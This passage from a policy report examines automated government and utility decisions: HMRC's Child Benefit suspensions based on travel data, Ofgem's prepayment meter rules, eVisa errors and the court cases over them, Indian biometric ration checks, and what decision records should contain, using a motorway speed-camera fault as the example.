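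HMRC took that result as support for suspending payments first, since its other Child Benefit checks found about 50 per cent ineligible. But the same result means that 1,411 eligible families, nearly four in ten of those suspended, lost their payments during the pilot. An earlier count, in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, a copy of a government answer to an MP, was 933. Successful appeals probably explain much of the rise, since The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 14 per cent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal.

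HMRC then changed the procedure before expanding it. At a workshop in May 2025, working-level staff moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, long after the payments had stopped. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. Staff at the workshop also agreed a new letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. HMRC did not test this letter on anyone. It had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, compared with six pages for other destinations, because HMRC wanted more information about rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement.

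A third change was accidental. The Home Office's search went back five years instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. HMRC had been monitoring the share of claimants who matched, which stayed about the same. The longer period made the search more likely to flag parents for an absence that ended before their child was born.

Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, as many as 5,240 in a single week, and suspended payments at the start of each one. It told the National Audit Office that this was not automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But staff who had only the travel record had little evidence to consider beyond the flag.

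Many of the flags were false because people had cancelled a trip at the last minute, or had flown out and come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. The Detail found a family whose child had had a seizure at the departure gate. The worst results came from Northern Ireland, where many people fly home to Dublin and cross the land border by road. Marks (2026), a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, reports that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90 per cent) were eligible.

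The Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026) reports that an HMRC director told MPs the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to show the problem. That is hard to accept, because at the later error rate about 126 of the 140 would have turned out to be eligible. The payroll check would have removed some of them early, but a breakdown by region should still have shown something badly wrong.

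HMRC began to notice the problem in mid-October, when calls from claimants rose and journalists and MPs started asking questions. By the end of the month it had stopped opening enquiries. It ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, gave them four more weeks to send evidence, apologised and backdated the payments. The National Audit Office credits it with reacting within two to four weeks.

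By the auditors' figures, HMRC had finished 93 per cent of the eligible cases by the end of December, but about 1,000 families were still left who had waited at least two months. HMRC had measured fraud found and losses prevented, but it had never recorded the average time for restoring payments and could not give the auditors a figure. It had predicted in its assessment beforehand that eligible claimants would face only a "small additional administrational burden". No single senior official was responsible for the scheme or for approving changes to it.

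### How many families lost payments wrongly

Published counts range from "over 8000" to 17,000. Most of the difference comes from what each count includes.

| Count | Given by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 8,000 | National Audit Office press release, June 2026 | Apparently the 8,829 people confirmed eligible through an individual enquiry, without the 5,327 whose payments the payroll check restored |
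| 13,700 | The Detail, from HMRC's figures of March 2026 | Everyone found eligible among about 23,800, with some 500 cases open |
| 14,156 | National Audit Office report, figures of April 2026 | 8,829 plus 5,327, out of 23,794, with 628 cases open |
| 14,400 | Marks, figures of 27 July 2026 | Everyone found eligible among about 23,700 closed cases |
| 17,048 | Treasury Committee, HMRC's figures for December 2025 | A count that HMRC later corrected |

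The highest figure, which Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* and others reported, was wrong. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of an HMRC letter, the early counts included cases that HMRC had screened but never opened. HMRC now puts the number for December at 12,800.

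The best current estimate is therefore 14,400 families, or 61 per cent of the closed cases. It could be too high or too low. HMRC accepted people's word over the telephone, so a few of the 14,400 may not have been eligible. But HMRC also ends payments to anyone who does not reply. Its count of ineligible claimants rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, as unanswered enquiries ran out of time, so most of those people were probably counted as ineligible because they had not replied. Many will have emigrated, but others may never have opened the letter.

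The pilot also looks better than the rollout because their rates use different denominators. The pilot's 61 per cent ineligible is a share of enquiries opened after the payroll check, while the rollout's 38 or 39 per cent is a share of cases that nobody had checked against payroll. As a share of all the matches HMRC investigated, the pilot's rate was 54 per cent. The judges in *Mathews* faced the same problem with disability decisions, because officials had reversed 58.6 per cent of those that people took to a hearing but 3.3 per cent of the total.

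The lowest count is still useful because it separates the effects of the two safeguards, checking and warning. If HMRC had run even the simplified payroll check at the start, 5,327 families would have kept their payments without ever hearing about the enquiry. The check would not have stopped the other 8,829 from losing their money, and only a warning could have helped them.

### What a month's notice would have cost

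A warning has a price, because HMRC keeps paying ineligible people while it waits for an answer. Suppose 9,000 ineligible claimants with one child each had received four more weeks of benefit at £27.05 a week:

9,000 × 4 × £27.05 = £973,800

That is about £1 million, or 1.6 per cent of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved through the first rollout.

The sum uses the weekly rate for 2026–27, which is slightly higher than the rate in force at the time. If every family had two children, the cost would be £1.6 million. The sum also assumes that HMRC would never recover the extra payments, but HMRC can reclaim them as a debt, so the true cost should be lower.

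The £60 million estimate is more doubtful. HMRC based it on about 9,500 ineligible claims, or £6,300 each, which equals four and a half years of payments for one child. HMRC therefore seems to have assumed that most of these claims would have continued for years. If they would have ended on their own after one year, the saving would be about £13 million, and a month's notice would cost nearly 8 per cent of it, which would still be affordable.

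The *Mathews* inequality gives a more precise answer. About 39 of every 100 people HMRC suspended were ineligible, so paying them for four more weeks would have cost an average of £42 per enquiry (0.39 × £108.20). If a warning had spared all the other 61 from suspension, Δp would be 0.61, and notice would have been worth its cost if a sudden suspension did more than £69 of harm to an average eligible family. If the warning had spared only half of them, the threshold would be £138. These families went without £108 or more, many while answering more than 70 questions about their lives, and one missed rent payment could do more than £138 of harm.

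At the pilot's 61 per cent, the threshold is £169. At 95 per cent it would be over £2,000, and the case for warning people first would depend on how many of them were poor. A better system therefore weakens the argument for notice, but only if it is much better than HMRC's was.

The first rollout also created extra work for HMRC, which handled more than 22,500 calls about it and had to go back through thousands of open cases. It paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that claimants had few complaints, but it may equally be low because claimants had to ask for compensation and show a loss or distress.

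### When acting first is justified

HMRC gave the auditors several reasons for suspending payments first. Child Benefit law allows suspension when eligibility is in question, HMRC had done the same in similar small checks, and the pilot had found a high rate of ineligible claims. It also argued that the scheme affected less than 1 per cent of recipients, whereas the obvious alternative was to make every family prove eligibility at regular intervals.

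The last argument is a good reason to use the travel data, but not to suspend payments before contacting people, since HMRC could have written to the same small group and kept paying them until they answered. HMRC had the legal power to suspend payments, but that doesn't establish whether it should have used it. A practice that does tolerable harm in a few hundred cases may do a great deal of harm in 23,794, especially when temporary staff are running it.

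Waiting is sometimes more dangerous than acting immediately. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed health inspectors to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing, because people might otherwise have eaten it and the owner could sue for its value later. Three conditions in that case carry over to automated decisions: delay would cause serious, irreversible harm, the evidence was strong and specific to the goods, and money could compensate for a mistake. A bank that sees a stranger emptying a customer's account is in much the same position, and a warning might only tip off the thief.

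Child Benefit met none of these conditions. Paying for another month while checking cost the state £108 per one-child claim, and it could try to recover the money. The evidence was a travel booking, and backdated payments could not undo all the harm to families without savings.

An operator that has to act first should choose the mildest measure that removes the danger. For example, it can hold one transfer instead of closing the account. It should contact the person the same day and let the measure lapse unless someone confirms it within a fixed time.

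HMRC has since adopted something close to the safer order. When it restarted in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the start of the process and added ferry and rail data. It also excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have a month to answer before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it decides whether to end the benefit. They need to send two kinds of evidence instead of four. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week and checked how each one was handled.

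The early results are encouraging. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 closed cases were ineligible, up from 39 per cent. The share may well rise, because about 4,100 enquiries had been opened by then and ineligible cases closed last in the first rollout. He now expects the whole scheme to save less than the £350 million originally forecast. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC proposes to extend the search period again, this time deliberately and with a check that the absence did not come before the claim.

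According to The Detail, most of the people HMRC investigates are self-employed or living on benefits, so the payroll check cannot clear them and they depend entirely on the warning. One advice group told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive, which uses up much of the month people have to reply. An operator that gets no reply should try another channel before it draws any conclusion from the silence.

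The National Audit Office wants the data matching to continue. It calls the use of travel records innovative and tells HMRC not to let this experience deter it from trying new methods, provided that it manages the risks. The results of the first rollout support that view. HMRC found about 9,300 people whom, by its own count, it had been paying wrongly, and it could have found nearly all of them while leaving the other 14,400 alone.

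### Prepayment meters in Great Britain

British energy suppliers must now take several steps before making the kind of decision that cut off Brandt's power. In early 2023, after reports about how British Gas contractors were fitting prepayment meters in indebted customers' homes, Ofgem asked suppliers to stop moving people to prepayment without their consent. Ofgem's *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023) then set out new licence conditions, which took effect on 8 November 2023.

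The conditions treat a remote command to a smart meter in the same way as a visit by an engineer with a court warrant. This closes an important gap, because a remote command involves no engineer at the door who might notice a baby or an oxygen machine.

Before an involuntary switch, the supplier must try at least ten times to contact the customer and must make a welfare visit to the home. It must also assess whether prepayment is safe and practicable for that particular household. Some households are excluded altogether:

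- those with a child under two;
- those where everyone is over 75 and nobody else is there to support them;
- those where someone depends on powered medical equipment or has an illness that makes a cold home dangerous;
- those where nobody is physically or mentally able to top up the meter.

If the switch goes ahead, the supplier must give the household £30 of initial credit or an equivalent period without disconnection, so that the power does not go off on the first evening.

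The welfare visit works as a second source because what a visitor sees does not come from the billing system. But its purpose is to find out whether the household can manage with a prepayment meter, so whether the debt exists may come up only if the customer raises it. Brandt would have raised it, and ten attempts to reach her would very likely have produced the bank statement in March, although the supplier would still have needed someone to trace the €140.

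These protections cost other customers money. Ofgem estimated that unpaid bills could add £4 to £16 a year to the cost of supplying each household, but stressed that the figures were very uncertain. It first proposed to exclude only people over 85. Suppliers objected to using age as a test and wanted a longer trial, while consumer groups wanted Ofgem to exclude more people, and Ofgem lowered the age after the consultation.

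In January 2024, Ofgem (2024) allowed EDF, Octopus and Scottish Power to resume involuntary switches as a last resort, on condition that they report data it can monitor. If a supplier switches an excluded household without following the rules, Ofgem expects it to pay compensation and restore the credit meter within 24 hours, which may still be too long for someone on an oxygen machine.

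## Providing another route when the system is wrong or unavailable

If an error cuts off power to a household with an oxygen machine, the household needs another source of power until its supplier corrects the error. The right fallback depends on whether the system is down, works but holds wrong data, or works for other people but not for the person who has to use it.

### Three failures in one system

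The UK's digital immigration record has failed in all three ways. On 31 December 2024, millions of residents' physical immigration documents expired, and an online record, the eVisa, replaced them. To prove a right to work or rent, the holder logs in to an account and generates a "share code", which the employer or landlord enters on a government website. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system*, the system searches dozens of databases each time someone checks a person's status, so a record may go wrong again after the Home Office has corrected it.

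*eVisa Problems* (2026), published by the migrant support organisation the3million, includes user reports of each failure. One traveller, about to board a flight to Britain, got an error message on their own phone and on an airline employee's. The traveller's husband, at work in Britain, generated a code on his laptop, but by then the gate had closed. Another person's eVisa had the wrong expiry date, and their employer was going to end their contract the next day. An elderly man with end-stage glaucoma had a valid visa but could not link it to an online account, even with a relative's help.

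These people need different things. A rule that lets employees keep working until the website returns solves the problem of an outage, but it does not help someone whose record wrongly says "expired", because the employer has received an answer and has no reason to doubt it. A telephone helpline may be enough for the man with glaucoma, but it cannot help the employee if its staff see the same wrong date.

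In April 2026 the Home Office made it harder for people who cannot use the online system to query their immigration status. Free Movement's *Ask the Home Office to check your immigration status is correct* (2026) reports that the Home Office replaced the downloadable query form with an online one and closed the postal and email routes. The service is meant partly for people without an eVisa, some of whom lack one because they could not complete the online process.

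### How many people are waiting at any moment

An operator cannot staff a fallback without knowing how many people will need it. The Home Office at first refused to release its error figures. The letter *Lord Hanson to Lord Oates* explains that extracting them would have cost too much, but that the department later decided to publish reports from its online form. Those reports show that it corrected 64,778 errors between September 2025 and May 2026, or about 7,200 a month. The count leaves out errors that nobody reported through the form or that the Home Office had yet to correct.

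A result from queueing theory called Little's law turns this monthly flow into a number of people waiting. It applies when people join and leave a queue at about the same rate:

L = λ × W

Here L is the average number of people in the queue, λ is the rate at which they join it and W is the average time they spend in it. If a correction takes ten days, or a third of a month, then

7,200 × 1/3 = 2,400

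So about 2,400 people have a reported but uncorrected error at any moment, assuming corrections take ten days. The Home Office says it aims to fix most problems within five working days and complex ones within 15. That is one to three calendar weeks, which gives a range of about 1,700 to 5,000 people.

A few very slow cases can take up a large share of the queue. If one case in a hundred took six months to correct, 72 such people would join the queue each month and 432 would be waiting at any time, about 15 per cent of the total. These people would be the most likely to lose a job or a home, but an operator that reports only its typical correction time would hardly notice them.

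The time should also be counted from the day the record became wrong, which may be long before the person finds out. If errors went unnoticed for two months on average, about 16,800 people would have a wrong record, and most wouldn't know until an employer or an airline checked it.

The Home Office's court evidence suggests a higher rate of errors. Computer Weekly's *Home Office sitting on data about scale of eVisa errors* reports that the public sent in 116,011 eVisa enquiries between April and October 2025. The Home Office found no error in 34,550 of them, which leaves 81,461, or about 11,600 a month. If corrections took the same ten days, about 3,900 people would be waiting. The ruling does not make clear which channels this count covers, so the fall to 7,200 may reflect fewer errors or a narrower count.

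The3million believes the true total is much higher. It had received 917 reports since April 2024 and estimates that for each one, another 500 people have a problem they do not report to it, or roughly 460,000 people in all. Narita, writing for the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association, explains that the3million based this ratio on two large incidents of known size, comparing the number of people affected with the number of reports it received. This is a reasonable way to estimate an order of magnitude, but two incidents are little evidence for a ratio, and people caught in a mass failure may be more or less likely to report it than people with an isolated problem. The estimate also includes problems other than wrong data, such as lost access and uncooperative airlines. By comparison, the error rate given in court would produce about 280,000 errors in two years.

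The Home Office says that it has issued more than ten million eVisas and that the vast majority of holders use them without any problems. Both claims are compatible with the error figures, since 2,400 people are about one in 4,200 of the total. The small share also makes a fallback affordable. If every person with a corrected error had needed a temporary document, and each document took a caseworker 15 minutes to issue, about 360 documents each working day would have taken 90 hours, or 13 caseworkers on seven-hour days. Secure printing, fraud checks and a telephone line for employers would add to that, though the operator could reduce the work by issuing documents only to people whose corrections were delayed.

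### Why the High Court upheld digital-only proof

Computer Weekly's *Landmark legal challenge against Home Office eVisa system heard* describes two people who asked the High Court to make the Home Office provide such a document. One, a refugee and trafficking survivor, opened the account and found the name from the false passport the traffickers had supplied. The Home Office took nine months to correct it. The other, a vulnerable adult with a child, was wrongly refused benefits because the share code produced the wrong status, and at first believed the refusal was right. That error lasted six months. Neither could get any other proof in the meantime.

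In *R (BSC and Suarez) v SSHD* (2026), the High Court accepted that mistakes in eVisas cause "real hardship", according to the summary of the judgment. They can prevent people from working, opening a bank account, claiming public funds, renting privately, getting free hospital care or holding a driving licence. Mr Justice Eyre nevertheless dismissed the claim on 30 March 2026, rejecting both of the claimants' grounds and finding it lawful to issue proof of immigration status only as an eVisa.

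The first ground was that the Home Secretary had "fettered her discretion". A public body with a legal discretion must not bind itself in advance so tightly that it never considers an exception. The claimants argued that the regulations let the Home Secretary issue an immigration document in physical or electronic form, so she had to be willing to consider a physical one in exceptional cases. The judge held that she only had to consider whether to issue a document at all, which she still did for each applicant. The form was only a mechanism for using the power, so she could choose one form for everybody.

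The claimants' second ground was that the policy was irrational. They argued that every digital system fails sometimes, and that a back-up for exceptional cases would reduce the hardship. The judge replied that people can legitimately disagree about whether a back-up should run alongside the eVisa, and that the Home Secretary's refusal was within the range of decisions open to her. He gave weight to a 12-month plan to stabilise the system and to the other help available. According to Computer Weekly, he saw weighing the general benefit of a digital system against the hardship to individuals as mainly a political judgement.

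The ruling concerns how far judges may interfere, and it gives designers little guidance, since a policy can be legally rational and still leave a refugee without benefits for nine months. The judge also observed that the Home Office had fixed some errors quickly once people threatened to sue or sued. He took this as evidence that the normal procedures were failing some people and that the errors could be fixed with proper attention. People with an urgent problem can still go to court over their own record, but a fallback that requires a lawyer will reach few of the people who need it.

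The IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, sets a better standard for operators. It accepts that the Brexit agreements allow digital-only status, but insists that the system must never prevent people from accessing or proving that status.

### The earlier ruling and its reversal

In June 2024 another judge had reached the opposite conclusion in *Refugee and Migrant Forum of Essex and London* (2024), a High Court case about people who apply to extend their stay before their permission runs out. Section 3C of the Immigration Act 1971 automatically continues their permission until the Home Office decides, which takes about a year on average. While they waited, their old card showed an expired date, and the Home Office sent them nothing to replace it. In 2019 about 370,000 people were in this position.

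Mr Justice Cavanagh held that failing to give them digital proof was irrational and breached a duty to consider children's welfare. He found that a substantial number of them suffered real hardship, that Parliament had intended them to be able to prove their rights immediately, and that the Home Office had given no reason why it could not extend eVisas to them. The last finding mattered most because eVisas already existed and the Home Office planned to give everyone one eventually.

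Neither part of that ruling stands. The Court of Appeal reversed the finding of irrationality in November 2025 (*Refugee and Migrant Forum of Essex and London & Anor*, 2025). The judges agreed that some people suffered serious harm but said that nobody knew how many. They also reasoned that Parliament could hardly have intended to require immediate proof when it passed the relevant laws in 1999 and 2014, because there was no practicable way to provide it then. The claimants had to prove irrationality, but they had not answered the Home Office's evidence that it could not make its gradual rollout immediate.

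In February 2026 the Court of Appeal overturned the finding on children's welfare as well, in *Refugee & Migrant Forum and Adjei v SSHD*, mainly because the claimants had not identified which decision they were challenging. Sir Nicholas Underhill admitted that this was "not wholly satisfactory", since there was real reason to doubt that the Home Secretary had considered children when she planned the rollout.

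In one case, the claimants with extended permission needed an eVisa because a printed card cannot show a permission whose end date is unknown. In the other, BSC and Suarez had been moved to the digital system and needed an alternative to it. The courts declined to intervene in both cases partly because the Home Office already had workarounds, so the quality of those workarounds matters.

### The workarounds already in place

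The landlord checking service is the best of them. A landlord whose prospective tenant cannot prove a right to rent asks the Home Office to check. If the Home Office has not done so within two days, the landlord automatically receives an email giving permission to let the property, so the Home Office bears the consequences of its own delay. Its weakness is that only the landlord can start the check, and a landlord with several applicants may choose one who doesn't need it.

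The employer checking service has the same weakness and gives no automatic answer. The Home Office aims to reply within five working days but did not monitor how long replies took. Cecilia Adjei, a healthcare support worker and one of the claimants in the 2024 case, lost two weeks' work waiting for one check and three weeks' waiting for another. A positive reply is valid for six months, so an employee who waits a year for a decision may have to ask the employer to request a check twice.

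At airports, an airline can call the Home Office's Carrier Support Hub. One passenger told the3million that an airline had refused to call it or to accept an email from the Home Office as proof. Of the 26 people who reported trouble proving their permission to airlines and other carriers between April and June 2026, seven could not travel as planned. The Home Office says the carrier decides whom to carry. An airline that wrongly refuses a passenger can often avoid paying compensation by describing the passenger as "inadequately documented", so it has little incentive to call the hub.

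The Home Office gave the court four reasons for not adding a back-up document: printed documents go out of date and people could misuse them, they would cost a substantial amount, they might cause practical difficulties in appeals against status decisions, and Parliament would have to change the law. The first is a good objection to a card that lasts for years, but a much weaker one to a document that lasts 30 days, since the Home Office already lets employers rely on a positive check for six months. The cost would depend on how many documents were issued, and the claimants asked for a back-up only in exceptional cases. The legal objection is hard to reconcile with the judge's reading of the regulations, under which a document may be physical or electronic.

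Home Office lawyers also argued that a printed document would repeat the error, because it would draw on the same data. That is true if a computer prints the document from the faulty record. But the judge pointed out that some eVisas had shown wrong information even though the underlying data were right, and the lawyers accepted this. A caseworker who works from the original letter granting permission would avoid both kinds of error, unless the letter was wrong.

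### A specification for each fallback

The table gives a workable design for each failure. The time limits are suggestions, and an operator should shorten them if harm would occur before they expire.

| | System down: continue the service | Wrong data: temporary document or manual entry | Person cannot use it: assisted channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No answer within a set time, such as two days for a tenancy or 15 minutes at a boarding gate | The person reports an error and the operator cannot correct it before harm begins | The person asks for help, or several attempts to log in fail |
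| Who authorises it | Nobody on the day; a senior official approves the rule in advance | A trained duty officer who can see the original decision | Any trained employee at a counter or on the telephone |
| Duration | Until the system returns, plus a short period for late checks | 30 days, with automatic renewal until the correction is complete | As long as the person needs it, which may be for life |
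| Recognition by others | An automatic message gives the employer, landlord or airline the same legal protection as a positive answer | The same protection, with a number that anyone relying on the document can verify by telephone | Staff issue the same code or notice that other people generate online |
| Limits on abuse | It preserves the last confirmed status and grants nothing new | Photograph, serial number and expiry date; a second officer checks a random sample | Identity check in person or by video; a helper can obtain proof but not change the record |
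| Return to the main system | The operator runs the missed checks and warns people before acting on a bad result | The operator corrects the source, tests a new code and only then cancels the document | Only if the person wants to return |

Recognition of the fallback document is the part most likely to fail, because it depends on people who do not work for the operator. An employer who risks a penalty for hiring the wrong person will not accept an unfamiliar letter. The law or the regulator must give anyone who relies on the fallback in good faith the same legal protection as someone who relied on the main system. Employers and airline staff also need to have seen the document before they are asked to accept it, so the operator should include them when it rehearses the fallback.

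An officer should be able to issue a temporary document once the person shows that they are probably entitled to the status it records, for example with a grant letter and a matching passport. The full investigation, including who caused the error, can follow while the document is in force. If the officer has to complete it first, the fallback will take as long as the correction and serve no purpose.

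A fallback must also be independent of whatever has failed. If a telephone line's staff log in to the same account system, the line will fail too. The3million quotes a Home Office web agent who told a user in June 2026 that the service had been failing "on and off" for about a week and suggested trying again the next day. If the operator had saved an offline copy of each person's last confirmed status every night, that agent could have helped. The copy would be up to a day old, so the Home Office would have to stop insisting that every check reflect the current record.

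### When to continue the service and when to withhold it

During an outage, the operator has to choose between serving some people who are not entitled and refusing some who are. Let q be the probability that the person is entitled, R the harm of wrongly refusing and S the harm of wrongly serving. Continuing is the better default when

q × R > (1 − q) × S

About 70 per cent of the eVisa enquiries concerned a real error. This gives a cautious estimate of 0.7 for q, because it unfairly assumes that all the other enquiries came from people seeking proof of a status they did not have. At that value, withholding is the better choice only if wrongly serving someone does more than 2.3 times the harm of wrongly refusing someone. A few extra weeks of unauthorised work rarely does that much more harm than the loss of a lawful job.

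The case for continuing service is strongest when the interruption is short. Losing power or missing a flight does harm at once, whereas the harm from serving someone who is not entitled usually builds up over time. This is also why British energy suppliers must give a household initial credit when they switch it to prepayment. As an outage goes on, the operator should start checking cases by hand, beginning with those where a mistake would do serious harm.

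A generous default can also change who applies. If applicants knew that an outage led to automatic approval, dishonest ones would wait for an outage to apply, and q would fall. Preserving the last confirmed status removes most of this incentive, because a person who had no permission before the outage would not gain it during one. A new applicant has no earlier status, so the operator may have to offer something smaller, such as emergency payments in place of a full benefit.

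An operator should withhold by default when a mistake could seriously and irreversibly hurt someone else. If its prescription system is down, a hospital pharmacy should withhold dangerous drugs until a doctor confirms the prescription, and it should have a doctor on call to do so. An operator should also withhold when it has specific evidence against the person, or when it suspects that an intruder caused the failure, since the last confirmed records may then be false.

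Even specific suspicion does not normally justify removing someone's proof without telling them. No5's *Court quashes refusal of authority to carry notice* (2025) describes a man with indefinite permission to stay in the UK who took a short holiday abroad after officials had told him in writing that he could return within two years. The Home Office then refused the airline authority to bring him back and withdrew his eVisa. The High Court quashed both decisions in *R (FD) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), partly because he had received no notice of the withdrawal and no chance to respond. The digital record was the only proof he could show, so withdrawing it had much the same effect as withdrawing the right it proved.

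### Manual overrides in Indian ration shops

The best evidence on what happens when a government tightens identity checks comes from India. The state of Jharkhand sells subsidised grain to poor households through private dealers, some of whom record fake sales and sell the grain elsewhere. To stop this, the state required buyers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine matched to their Aadhaar number, the national biometric ID.

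Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the reform in two parts. They tested the fingerprint checks in a randomised experiment, comparing sub-districts randomly chosen to introduce the machines first with the others. The second part was a natural experiment on what they call reconciliation, in which the state began to use the machines' sales records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have, and sent that much less. Reconciliation had no randomly chosen comparison group, so its effects are harder to separate from those of other changes at the time.

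The fingerprint checks did not reduce leakage. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, reports that they increased exclusion by 2.4 per cent and made collecting rations more costly for households. The exclusion was concentrated among households that had not linked their ration card to an Aadhaar number when the reform began. Corruption fell over the reforms as a whole, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

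Critics led by the economist Jean Drèze objected to how the researchers presented these results. Their rejoinder, also in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, argues that reconciliation was short-lived and that the diagnosis remains "pain without gain". The researchers replied that they trust the natural experiment as much as the randomised one, but conceded that they should have kept the two separate. Both sides agree that the fingerprint checks burdened families and saved no grain.

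An earlier reform in another state, Andhra Pradesh, worked much better. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) evaluated biometric smartcards for paying wages and pensions there, also using a randomised rollout. Leakage fell, access did not suffer, and beneficiaries overwhelmingly preferred the new system. One difference was that officials in Andhra Pradesh could override the biometric check and pay people manually.

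Manual overrides probably contributed to the difference, but neither experiment assigned them at random. The two states also ran different programmes: Andhra Pradesh paid out money, while the other state sold grain. Andhra Pradesh also changed who delivered the payments as well as how people proved their identity. The comparison supports building an override into a new identity check, but it cannot show how many people the override would keep from being excluded.

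In Jharkhand, the households at greatest risk had no linked number, so an override that helped only people with worn fingerprints would have missed them. The dealer should not be able to authorise an override unchecked, because he could record a false manual sale and keep the grain. An official could approve each override by telephone, or the state could let the dealer proceed and later ask a random sample of households what they received.

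When reconciliation led the state to deliver less grain to a dealer who had already sold the missing stock, the shop had less for the families who came next. An override could confirm a family's entitlement, but the family would still go without its ration unless the state had kept a reserve of grain to send to the shop.

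## Recording each decision so that it can be reconstructed

An official who overrides a fingerprint check, or a caseworker who corrects an eVisa, can fix one case without learning what went wrong. To find the fault and everyone else it affected, the operator has to reconstruct the original decision, but by then may have overwritten the data or replaced the software. A decision record preserves the details as they were when the decision was made. The case of the variable speed cameras on England's motorways is a good guide to what the record should contain, because each log could look correct when read separately.

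### One speeding offence in two logs

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, varies the speed limit on busy stretches to keep traffic moving. Electronic signs above the road display the limit, and cameras enforce it. After a camera upgrade that began in 2019, the signs and cameras sometimes changed limits at different times, about ten seconds apart according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*.

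That gap could catch careful drivers. A camera could keep enforcing the lower limit for a few seconds after the limit went up. Drivers could also lose the time they need to slow down when the limit dropped. Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025) describes a ten-second grace period for slowing down.

A ministerial statement of December 2025, Lightwood's *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, puts the number of wrong activations since 2021 at about 2,650 out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras, or about one in 2,260. Fewer drivers than that were wrongly penalised, since police do not act on every activation.

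A hypothetical driver, Martin Hale, passes under a sign at 52 mph just after the limit has risen from 40 to 60 mph. In this example, the camera activates at 46 mph when enforcing a 40 mph limit.

| Time | Sign log | Camera log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:04:30 | Showing 40 | Enforcing 40 |
| 14:05:00 | Changes to 60 | |
| 14:05:07 | | Car at 52 mph, limit 40: activation |
| 14:05:10 | | Changes to 60 |

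The camera log is internally consistent and shows a car well above the limit. The sign log shows a routine change of limit and doesn't include any cars. A reviewer has to compare the two logs to see that the sign had been showing 60 for seven seconds when Hale drove past.

Testing the camera would not have helped Hale, because calibration checks whether a camera measures speed correctly, and he really was driving at 52. Avon and Somerset Police's *M4/M5 Smart HADECS3X Speed* lists calibration certificates for cameras of this type from the years of the fault. According to Hansard (2026), the transport minister Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that the problem came from "the interaction of two systems".

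The comparison also depends on the clocks. If the camera's clock ran ten seconds slow, its log would put the activation at 14:04:57 and the change of limit at 14:05:00. The two logs would then agree, and Hale would appear to have been speeding under a sign that showed 40. The operator therefore has to record how far apart the clocks are. It also has to record when the sign lit up, since the control room may have sent the command several seconds earlier.

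### The fields of a decision record

A proper record of Hale's activation would include the limit shown on the sign as well as the limit the camera used. The fields below can also be used to record a benefit refusal or a meter switch.

| Field | What to keep | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Case number, person or vehicle, device or program, numbers of linked records | To find everything about this case, and other cases from the same device |
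| Input values | Each value the system used, with its source and time | To compare it with an independent source |
| Legal rule | The provision in force that day, including any grace period | To check that the law allowed the decision |
| Software and model version | The exact version and settings of every component | To find other cases that the same fault affected |
| Thresholds | The value that triggered action, and who set it | To see how close the case was to the line |
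| Output | The result or score before anyone edited it | To separate the system's error from a person's |
| Alternatives considered | Other possible actions, and the reason for rejecting each | To judge whether a milder measure would have been enough |
| Human actions and reasons | Who opened the case, what they saw, for how long, what they decided and why | To tell whether anyone really considered it |
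| Notice sent | The text, channel and date, with any proof of delivery | To work out when the time for an appeal began |
| Later corrections | The new value, its author, date and reason, and who has been told | To see who may still be relying on the old value |

Input values are the hardest to reconstruct, because most databases keep only the current value. Once Lena Brandt's supplier credits the missing €140 to her account, her balance no longer shows a debt, and a reviewer cannot see why the program switched her meter. The operator should record the correction as a new entry and keep the original value.

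The fields about the human reviewer matter most when the operator claims that a person made the decision. For the employee who approves the meter switches, the opening and closing times would be about ten seconds apart.

Operators will be tempted to leave the alternatives out of the record. For a camera, the only alternative is to discard the capture, but Brandt's supplier could have phoned her or offered a payment plan. If the record lists none, a reviewer may reasonably suspect that nobody thought of any.

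Each record can be small because thousands of decisions share the same rule and software version. The records can all point to one stored copy, provided the operator keeps that copy for as long as any record points to it.

### Reviewability and record sufficiency

Hale's record would expose the mismatch, but it could not explain why an upgrade let signs and cameras drift apart. For that a reviewer needs documents from years before he drove past. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh developed an approach called reviewability, which covers the whole life of an automated system. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, describes how they divide it into four stages and ask what the operator should record at each. For the cameras, the stages would look roughly like this:

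- Commissioning: the contract states the longest acceptable delay between sign and camera, and who answers for a mismatch.
- Building: test reports show whether anyone tried the upgraded camera while a sign was changing.
- Deciding: each activation has its own decision record.
- Investigating: the file on a complaint shows what staff checked and which explanations they ruled out.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh leave the format of these records open. Brandes, an independent researcher, published a test for individual records in November 2026. Under this test, a record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the outcome, see what others may rely on it for, repeat the decision or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it.

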